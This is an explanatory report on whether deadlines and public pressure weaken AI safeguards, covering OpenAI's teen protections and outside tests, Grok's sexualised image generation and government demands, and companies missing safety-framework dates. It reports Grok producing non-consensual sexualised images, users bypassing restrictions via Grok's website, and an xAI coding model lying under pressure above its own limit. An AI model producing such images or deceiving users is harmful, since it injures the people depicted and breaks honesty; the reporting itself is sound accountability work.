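The drug studies may understate the danger of deadlines for AI safeguards, because the deadlines they examine shorten only the last stage of a long process. They apply to an official reviewing another organisation's product, usually after the company has spent five to ten years on human trials. An AI developer with a month to deliver a safeguard has to design, build and test it in that month, often with no outside review at the end. Developers also have commercial reasons to release that an FDA reviewer doesn't share.

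The drug evidence may, in another way, overstate the risk of rushing safeguards. Unlike a hurried drug, which exposes patients to a new product, a hurried safeguard usually adds some protection to an existing product, and its developer can keep improving it.

The finding about informal deadlines probably applies best to AI safeguards. A publicly promised date is more like the end of December than the FDA's review deadline, because nobody imposes a fine for missing it but everyone would like to finish by then. If officials in several countries hurry to finish pending work before the year ends, developers may well hurry to keep a promise to grieving parents or angry ministers. This is an argument by analogy, however, and it provides no estimate of how much worse the resulting safeguards would be.

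An estimate for AI safeguards would need records that mostly don't exist. Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected drug injuries to an FDA database, and even that misses a great many cases, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Failures of AI safeguards are seldom recorded publicly at all. The sample would also be small. The corrected 2008 comparison used 314 drugs, and its findings were still open to dispute. If a researcher could find 12 hurried and 12 unhurried safeguards, and they failed at the same rates as those drugs, about two of the hurried safeguards would fail and one or none of the unhurried ones. Safeguards may fail much more often than drugs, which would make a difference easier to detect, but someone would first have to test them all in the same way and record how close to its deadline each one was released.

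## What happened when OpenAI built protections for teenagers under public pressure?

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT within a month and released them on September 29. Outside testers then found that alerts to parents often came more than a day late and sometimes didn't come at all. In August 2026 the company launched a separate mode for teenagers. Testers found that some of its protections worked and others failed, and that ChatGPT mentioned crisis hotlines less often than before the launch.

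### From the lawsuit to the first controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

OpenAI published a response the same day. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) said that the company had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to speak now. It didn't name the Raines. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training can degrade as messages accumulate. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that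 its rules forbid. The company also said that parental controls would come "soon".

A week later OpenAI changed "soon" to "within the next month". On September 16, in *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025), it narrowed the deadline to the end of September and announced a second safeguard, age prediction, without giving a date. The system would estimate whether a user was under 18 and move suspected minors to a restricted version of ChatGPT. If it was unsure, it would treat the user as a minor, and adults could prove their age to leave the restricted version. Fairplay (2025), a group that campaigns for children's safety online, replied the same day that OpenAI shouldn't aim ChatGPT at minors at all until it was proven safe for them.

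OpenAI launched the controls on September 29, one day before the end of the month. A parent who linked accounts with a teenager could block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. OpenAI said that software flags a possible danger, a small team of trained people reviews it, and the company then contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification. A parent may not be warned in time if the software misses the danger, or if the reviewers misjudge it or take too long. OpenAI warned that the system might raise false alarms, and it set no target for how quickly it would alert parents.

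### Alerts that arrived a day late

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had advised OpenAI on the controls. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI assessments, called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch post. Less than four weeks later, on October 23, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. It credited OpenAI with meaningful progress but reported that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently took more than 24 hours to arrive, which would be too late in a real crisis.

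Torney later said that alerts had taken from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and that sometimes none came even though the testers' messages were explicit (Engadget, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). Neither account gives the number of alerts sent and missed, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Lyonne Zhu, a fellow at the Family Online Safety Institute, tested the controls separately with a simulated teenager's account. Some safeguards worked as intended, but in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* she raised concerns about delayed enforcement, weak age checks, exposure to risky content and purchases made in the chat. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates her evaluation to November 2025.

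Also in November, Common Sense Media and a Stanford Medicine laboratory reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions in teenagers and respond appropriately. OpenAI's September date can't explain why its competitors' chatbots had the same weakness, but it could have contributed to the late alerts, which depended on a detection and review system OpenAI had just built.

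### Age prediction and a separate teen mode

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026. Adults the system mistook for minors could regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) connected the rollout to OpenAI's plan to allow adult content, which the company later held back.

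In July OpenAI also began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to *家長控制簡介* (OpenAI, 2025), the Chinese edition of its post on parental controls.

ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT applies to accounts of known or suspected 13- to 17-year-olds, rather than a separate app or model. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), the company promised stronger default protections, study tools, reminders to take breaks, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. ChatGPT would also no longer use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it had feelings.

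The new default should cover more teenagers, because parents no longer have to switch the content protections on. In the Los Angeles Times, Ryan McBain, who studies AI and youth mental health at the research organisation RAND, welcomed the change. But he pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the share of teenagers its system identifies. The company had published scores from its own tests of how the model treats under-18s, but not the prompts, the number of cases or the detailed grading instructions. Parental alerts still reached only families who had linked their accounts.

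Some of the features didn't exist when OpenAI announced them. The eating-disorder alerts went live on September 10, more than three weeks after the announcement, and other features took more than four weeks. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) criticises OpenAI for not telling parents when each feature became active. During those weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could easily have believed the alerts were already working.

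### Did an outside date set the timing?

| Date | What OpenAI did | What was happening around it |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Said parental controls would come "soon" | Adam Raine's parents sued the company |
| September 2 and 16, 2025 | Promised the controls within a month, then by the end of September | Lawsuits and bad headlines continued |
| September 29, 2025 | Released the controls | OpenAI had been consulting two state attorneys general |
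| January 20, 2026 | Began rolling out age prediction | 42 attorneys general had recently demanded stronger safeguards |
| August 18, 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens | Adam's Law, a California chatbot bill, was still unsigned |
| September 10, 2026 | Switched on eating-disorder alerts | California's governor signed Adam's Law |

The August 2025 post, in which OpenAI wrote that it was speaking earlier than planned, is the only direct evidence that pressure changed the company's timing, and it concerns only the date of an announcement. OpenAI said it was already building family tools, but didn't explain why it chose a month for the controls. Vaishnavi J, a consultant and former head of youth policy at Meta, argued that lawsuits and headlines had forced OpenAI to act (J, *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, 2025). This is plausible, but it is an outsider's judgement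 and doesn't establish that the company would otherwise have taken longer.

Officials were also pressing the company. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the parental controls, but it did not mention a deadline from them. In December the attorneys general of 42 states urged technology companies to better protect children and vulnerable users, as Fox News reported in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*. OpenAI introduced age prediction the next month, but it had announced the feature in September and also had a commercial reason to separate adults from minors.

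Governor Gavin Newsom had signed an earlier chatbot law in 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill within hours (Associated Press, *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media*, 2026). The earlier law applied some duties only when a company knew that a user was a minor. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, goes further by requiring companies either to establish users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026). It doesn't take effect until July 2027, so it can't have required the August 2026 launch. OpenAI may have wanted something to show while the bill was pending, or a study product ready for the new school year, but it gave neither reason in its launch post.

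The eating-disorder alerts went live the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, which OpenAI publicly supported that same day. No source links the launch to the signing beyond the shared date.

### How Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts between July 13 and August 17, 2026, before OpenAI launched the teen mode. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts between August 25 and September 28. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly, and the institute published the results on October 7.

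The mental health part contained 390 distinct prompts. Before the comparison, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource. Testers then recorded what each response contained. The results below are for those 201 prompts, run on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

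| What the response contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three resources | 77% | 74% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline mentions attracted the most attention, but the psychiatrists hadn't said that every prompt needed a hotline, so the figure for any resource is closer to their standard. ChatGPT failed to give any resource when one was warranted in 23% of cases before the launch and 26% after. If each percentage is based on 201 responses, the difference is about six responses and could easily be due to chance. Hotline mentions fell by about 20 responses, which is harder to attribute to chance. The teen mode clearly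 didn't fix referrals, but it's uncertain whether it made them worse overall.

The changes also varied widely by topic. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. For suicide and self-harm they fell from 88% to 77%, although the share of responses with any resource stayed at 88%. Substance-use responses improved from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT never named a hotline for eating disorders in either round, but the share of responses with any resource rose from 78% to 83%. It also gave a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which warranted one.

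The institute had set a pass mark of 95% for crisis referrals on its five most severe harms. ChatGPT fell below it on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality, as in psychosis or mania. The institute chose the 95% mark itself, but parents can still learn more from an outside standard than from a promise with no figure.

ChatGPT's responses also became about half as long, which should help a teenager in distress, but they were harder to read. On matched prompts, their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, nearly every response to a crisis prompt contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

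The homework protections had little effect. With Study mode off, a new reminder encouraging the teenager to work through the assignment step by step appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. Testers could also easily get around the study periods and blackout hours that parents had set. OpenAI's help pages accurately describe the study periods as a default for new chats rather than a lock.

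### Protections that held

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch. It generally declined to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the crisis resources it named were current. Its advice on subjects like puberty, friendship and family conflict mostly suited the user's age.

The clinicians who reviewed the responses thought much of the crisis advice was sound, and in some areas better than in the summer. When a supposed 13-year-old described dangerous physical symptoms of an eating disorder, ChatGPT recognised them and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. The institute called such responses "the kind of answers we want a teen to get". Its main criticism was that ChatGPT did not send people to outside help reliably enough.

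ChatGPT already firmly refused sexual roleplay in July, so those refusals can't be attributed to the new mode. OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT wouldn't imply it had feelings made little visible difference. The institute ran 168 prompts on subjects such as friendship, crushes and the chatbot's own preferences, and most of the answers were functionally the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT still described things it liked or feared, sometimes with a disclaimer.

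### Did parents receive alerts?

Before the teen mode launched, Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on youth and families, said the company aimed to notify parents within an hour of a worrying prompt. Employees would review everything the software flagged before contacting a parent. The institute tried to find out what would trigger an alert.

Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenagers' ages and linked each one to a parent's account before starting a conversation. In conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, they played four characters: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

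Alerts did arrive during the longer mental health tests, but rarely:

- **Before the launch,** testers ran 990 prompts on one linked account over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. They received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.
- **After the launch,** testers ran 450 prompts on another linked account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. They again received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic concerned.

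The second pair of alerts met OpenAI's target and came much faster than those in autumn 2025. OpenAI doesn't promise an alert for every message, so dividing two alerts by 251 prompts wouldn't give a meaningful detection rate. Neither alert showed when the conversation had happened, and OpenAI didn't repeat either one when the testers kept discussing the same dangers.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single conversation. If so, a teenager who first discloses a crisis after a year of using ChatGPT for homework might be no better protected than the new accounts were.

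The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the two groups of accounts differed in other ways. Accounts with weeks of worrying messages had also existed for weeks, and the dedicated test used free accounts, while at least some of the alerts went to parents of teenagers with paid accounts. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and any conversation with them before September 10 came too early to trigger the new alerts.

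OpenAI offered another explanation when it reviewed a draft of the report, saying that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It has since added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue might have delayed some messages (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

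The institute didn't say how many accounts were past the three-hour mark, and that number greatly affects what can be concluded from the absence of alerts. Suppose there were 13 accounts, each with the same chance of producing an alert. If all 13 could receive alerts, a result of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true alert rate of up to about 21%. If only six could, the limit is about 39%. Either rate would be poor for explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but with only six accounts, chance could much more easily explain the result.

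A parent who links accounts because a child is in trouble that evening has no working alert during the three-hour wait. Until OpenAI updated the help page, parents had little way of knowing this. For comparison, the institute reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers telephoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

### Accounts that never moved to teen mode

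ChatGPT asks new users for their age but didn't ask any of the institute's testers to prove it. A teenager who claims to be an adult therefore depends on age prediction for protection.

The institute tested this with several accounts registered with an age of 19. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 distinct prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They discussed middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to teen mode.

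In September 2025 OpenAI promised to apply the under-18 version of ChatGPT whenever it wasn't confident of someone's age. That rule seems to clearly cover a user who claims to be 13 on an account registered with an adult's age. The institute warned that parents who see ChatGPT respond to their child's real age might wrongly assume that the teen protections are on.

A week may be too short to test a system that also considers an account's age and patterns of use. Tests with a few invented users also can't measure how often the system detects real teenagers, and it may detect many who are unlike those users. Only OpenAI has the data to calculate that rate, and Torney complained at the launch that the company hadn't published how often age prediction misses teenagers or mistakes adults for them.

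### How much weight can the results bear?

The before-and-after design is stronger than a single test because it provides a baseline. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of such a change from those of the teen mode. The loss of hotline mentions might have nothing to do with the new protections. The cause makes no difference to a teenager in crisis, but it matters for judging whether the launch itself did harm. OpenAI could settle the question by running the same model with the teen mode on and off.

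The institute also didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed with one another. This is a small problem for the hotline figures, since a response either names a hotline or doesn't, but a more serious one for judgements about whether advice was clinically sound or whether the chatbot sounded too much like a friend. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and testers didn't cover voice conversations or group chats.

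The institute receives some of its money from the technology industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the findings (Los Angeles Times, *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports that Common Sense Media also takes money from other companies whose products it evaluates. If OpenAI's money had influenced the report, the report would probably have been less critical. But Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, so it had a stake in showing that such a law was needed, and its report says that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements.

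OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that most of the testing may have begun and ended before parental controls were fully activated, which would make the results inaccurate. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports the institute's reply that OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched. Both statements can be true, because a feature can be available to everyone while a newly linked account still has to wait for it.

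OpenAI's objection mainly concerns the alerts. A three-hour wait for parental notifications doesn't explain why ChatGPT left out crisis resources, completed homework or kept a self-described 13-year-old in the adult version. OpenAI also said the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work in practice, but it published no rates of its own for alerts or age prediction in reply. On the day of the report, it released figures on how many teenagers used its learning tools.

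The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the service until independent tests had verified the protections. On November 5, OpenAI was still disputing the tests behind the rating in a statement to Marketplace for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). OpenAI did not name any fix to the alerts, the crisis referrals or age prediction in that statement.

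## What happened when governments demanded an immediate fix to Grok's image generator?

In January 2026, governments on three continents demanded that the social network X stop its chatbot, Grok, from undressing people in photographs. X restricted Grok twice within two weeks of the first demand. Grok's public account then produced far fewer sexualised images, but reporters who used the chatbot privately still got most of the images they asked for.

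Grok comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it in X or through its own app and website. In December 2025 Grok began offering image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users asked Grok to undress women, and some children, in ordinary photographs, and its account posted the results publicly.

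Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced work out to about 160,000 a day or at least 200,000, depending on the source. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who studied the Grok account's posts for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* estimates at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. DW puts the total at about three million in under two weeks, including tens of thousands that appeared to show children.

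Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to Anews' *California orders Musk’s xAI to stop sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Some of the research doesn't contradict him, because it counted images of apparent minors in minimal clothing. But *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, from the California Attorney General's Office, refers to reports of photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

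### What each government demanded

| Date in January 2026 | Government or regulator | Demand or action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | India | Remove the material, review Grok and report back | 72 hours for the report, later extended to January 7 |
| 8 | European Commission | Preserve internal documents about Grok | None for a fix |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Temporary blocks on Grok | None |
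| 12 | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Investigation of X | None |
| 14 and 16 | California | Investigation of xAI, then a cease-and-desist letter | Immediate |
| 16 | Japan | Request for improvements | Immediate |

Only India set a specific date, and that date applied only to X's report. By January 11, X had taken down content and deleted 600 accounts, and government sources said it had "accepted its mistake", according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. Deleting accounts punishes people who have already made images but doesn't stop the generator from making more.

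Indonesia and Malaysia put pressure on X through blocks, which make a company lose users from the first day. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, indicated that he was open to banning X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

### The paywall and the January 14 restrictions

On January 9, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The Los Angeles Times' *California launches investigation into child porn on Elon Musk’s AI site* (2026) describes this restriction as applying on X. It shut out the vast majority of X users, and in theory X could trace the rest through their payment details.

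The paywall did not block requests from paying users. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that X had merely made the ability to create illegal pictures "a premium service". Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that offenders are identified after the image has been made. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

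X went further on January 14. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes the company's statement, which contains two restrictions of different breadth:

| Restriction | Products | Countries | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing of photographs to show real people in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X | All | Grok's own app and website |
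| No generating of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Grok's account and "Grok in X" | Only those where such images are illegal | Grok's own app and website, and every other country |

Both restrictions applied to all users, including subscribers, which fixed the main weakness of the paywall. But X didn't name the countries in the second row, so users couldn't tell from the announcement whether that restriction applied where they lived. The statement also didn't mention the app or the website, and someone who read only that X had stopped Grok from undressing people could easily miss that.

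### What testers found

Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexual deepfakes privately at midday on January 16. Two larger checks followed.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed 2,000 user conversations on January 19. Desmarais reports for Euronews, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers found that users could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website instead of X, or Grok Imagine, its image and video tool.

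This shows that a workaround existed, but it doesn't give a failure rate. A sample of what users made can't show how many requests Grok refused, and some of the images may have depicted invented adults, whom the January 14 restrictions didn't cover. Euronews tried a request on January 20, and Grok refused it. Grok also said that users could no longer reliably make such images, but a chatbot's description of its own filters is poor evidence that they work.

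Reuters ran a test with known inputs. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on February 3, nine reporters in the US and Britain submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told Grok that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled those. The fuller text, in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives these counts:

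| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

The first batch began on the day of X's announcement, so Grok might have handled some of those requests before the changes fully took effect. That explanation doesn't apply to the second batch, which came two weeks later and five days after Reuters first asked the companies for comment. The lower share in the second batch may reflect an improvement, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. X and xAI didn't say whether they had changed anything in between.

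Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 unsuccessful cases. In others it didn't respond, returned a generic error or produced images of different people, so those failures may not have come from a filter. A safeguard clearly acted on 7% of the 98 requests and could have acted on at most 24%.

The reporters also put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all.

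Reuters did find that Grok's public account, where X had most clearly promised an improvement, was no longer producing sexualised images at the same rate. This helped victims because the account had been publishing the images to everyone on X as soon as it made them. Someone who makes an image privately can still post it, but must do so as a separate step.

Ofcom's update of October 14, 2026 is hard to reconcile with Reuters' tests. It said that after talks with the regulator in January, xAI had also blocked people from using the standalone service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters' counts combine reporters in both countries, but at least one reporter in London obtained such images. The block may have come after the tests, or it may have often failed. If those requests went through a product that the block already covered, the safeguards had a detection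 problem as well as gaps in coverage.

### Official reactions and the proceedings since

Officials generally applauded the January 14 announcement, but the European Commission said it would assess whether the changes effectively protected people in the EU. California sent its cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and the Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26, before Reuters published its results. When Reuters asked regulators about those results, the Commission pointed to its existing investigation, and Ofcom said its own was "a matter of the highest priority". Neither announced a new demand or deadline in response.

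xAI repeatedly answered reporters' questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies". It gave a fuller answer in November, which Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes. The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and said it reports offenders to the police.

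The legal proceedings have moved much more slowly than the fixes. In its October update, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. It had not yet issued a provisional view, and X would have a right to reply to one before any final decision. The investigation doesn't cover image creation in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

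The EU case was also still undecided in early December, when the EU's ban on systems that make such images took effect. The case covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and submitted a report on them before adding them to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If X didn't, its breach began before any government set a deadline. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

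The US cases are more directly about the fixes. On November 23 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading", because people could still make the images through the separate app and website. It also alleges that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order against further ones.

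X could reply that its January 14 statement was literally accurate because it named the products it covered. But Virginia also accuses the companies of failing to deal promptly with users who openly traded ways around Grok's limits, so its case doesn't depend on that statement alone. No court has ruled on any of this, and both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports.

### Did the pressure make protection faster, or narrower?

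The demands very probably brought protection sooner. X introduced the paywall a week after India's letter and the wider restrictions five days after that, while criticism was growing almost daily. The timing doesn't show which government mattered most. The paywall came before the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, although OPB presents it as partly a response to them. Ofcom's account of its talks with xAI is the most direct evidence that a regulator obtained a particular change, though Ofcom has an interest in taking credit. Bad publicity might eventually have led X to act without government pressure, but xAI had marketed Grok's "spicy mode" and gave little sign of wanting to restrict it.

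The protection was also narrow, but the deadlines are less clearly to blame for that. Three rival chatbots already refused these requests, so xAI didn't need to invent a new kind of safeguard. It could have extended the January 14 restrictions to its own app and website, or switched off image editing there until they were ready. In Reuters' second test, three weeks after India's extended deadline, the chatbot still complied with two-thirds of the requests.

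Commercial choices explain the gaps at least as well as haste does. Virginia alleges that xAI, in its published instructions, told Grok to presume good intentions and set few limits on sexual content. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. The staff shortage came before the demands for a fix, and haste may have made matters worse because a team that small would struggle with any urgent demand.

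The demands themselves may have contributed too. Officials were reacting mostly to images publicly visible on X, and X restricted Grok's public account most tightly. It restricted image generation elsewhere on X only in places where the images were already illegal. A company that wanted to end a crisis with as few changes as possible would do much the same, however long it had.

The company restricted the standalone service further under later pressure that came without a public deadline. By October, after more talks with Ofcom, it had stopped people with British internet addresses from using Grok's image tools to make, view or share pornography. It had also restricted sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots, but only for users in Britain.

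## Do frontier developers finish their safety frameworks and checks by the dates they promise?

Most of the leading AI companies have now published a safety framework. Several were late, and graders found that even the highest-scoring framework fell far short of what other high-risk industries expect. The safeguards these frameworks call for are due when each new model launches, and the developer picks that date itself. In 2026 OpenAI launched one model with safeguards that critics said broke the company's own rules, and another with final safeguards that government testers had been unable to check.

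### Who published by the Paris summit

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until February 10, 2025, to publish a framework, according to the Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises. In the text of the commitments that AGORA reproduces, the companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and describe what they would do if a model reached one.

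METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, sorts the original signatories as follows:

| Companies | What they had published |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | A framework |
| xAI | A draft |
| IBM, Samsung | A summary of existing practices (IBM) and a framework for AI that runs on devices (Samsung) |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework |

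The Midas Project used a stricter test. Nine days after the due date, it reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully met the commitment. Meta was one of the ten, even though it had published on time, as the top row of the table shows. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with frameworks, including xAI and two from outside the original sixteen, Magic and NVIDIA. Ten months after the summit, the six companies in the table's bottom two rows were still not among the twelve.

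### How xAI missed its own date

xAI had something to show on the day of the summit, but it was plainly unfinished. In a draft dated February 10, xAI (2025) said it expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development", which left out the versions of Grok that people were already using. Most of the numbers were placeholders. On a test of practical virology knowledge, for instance, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI also admitted that its plans for preventing a loss of control over its models were not fully developed, and said it planned to release an updated version within three months.

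xAI had published nothing new when the three months ran out on May 10, according to Midas Project findings reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). xAI (2025) eventually published an update dated August 20, 102 days after the deadline. In July, it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

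The August version covered models already in use and set two real limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. However, xAI dropped the limits the draft had suggested for six tests of dangerous biological knowledge and hacking skill. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the loss of such limits the biggest difference between the two versions. The extra time produced a policy that applied to real products, but it's doubtful that the policy was any stricter.

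A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9% on MASK, above the limit of 50%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings. But the section of xAI's framework on loss of control made the limit a condition of deployment and didn't exempt any type of model. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

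### Models released ahead of their safety reports

Google met the Seoul deadline for its safety framework but had trouble with the reports that should accompany its models. In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. The Seoul signatories had agreed to report publicly on what their models can and can't do, but the agreement set no deadline for doing so after a launch, so a company that launches a model without a report can say the report is still coming.

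A second Google case concerns what counts as a new model. Google's framework requires a fresh evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

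A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, which would mean that people used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor. The timing makes this a reasonable guess, but Google hadn't confirmed it. If Google ran the additional evaluations before the launch, as its second answer implies, the testing was on time and only the publication was late.

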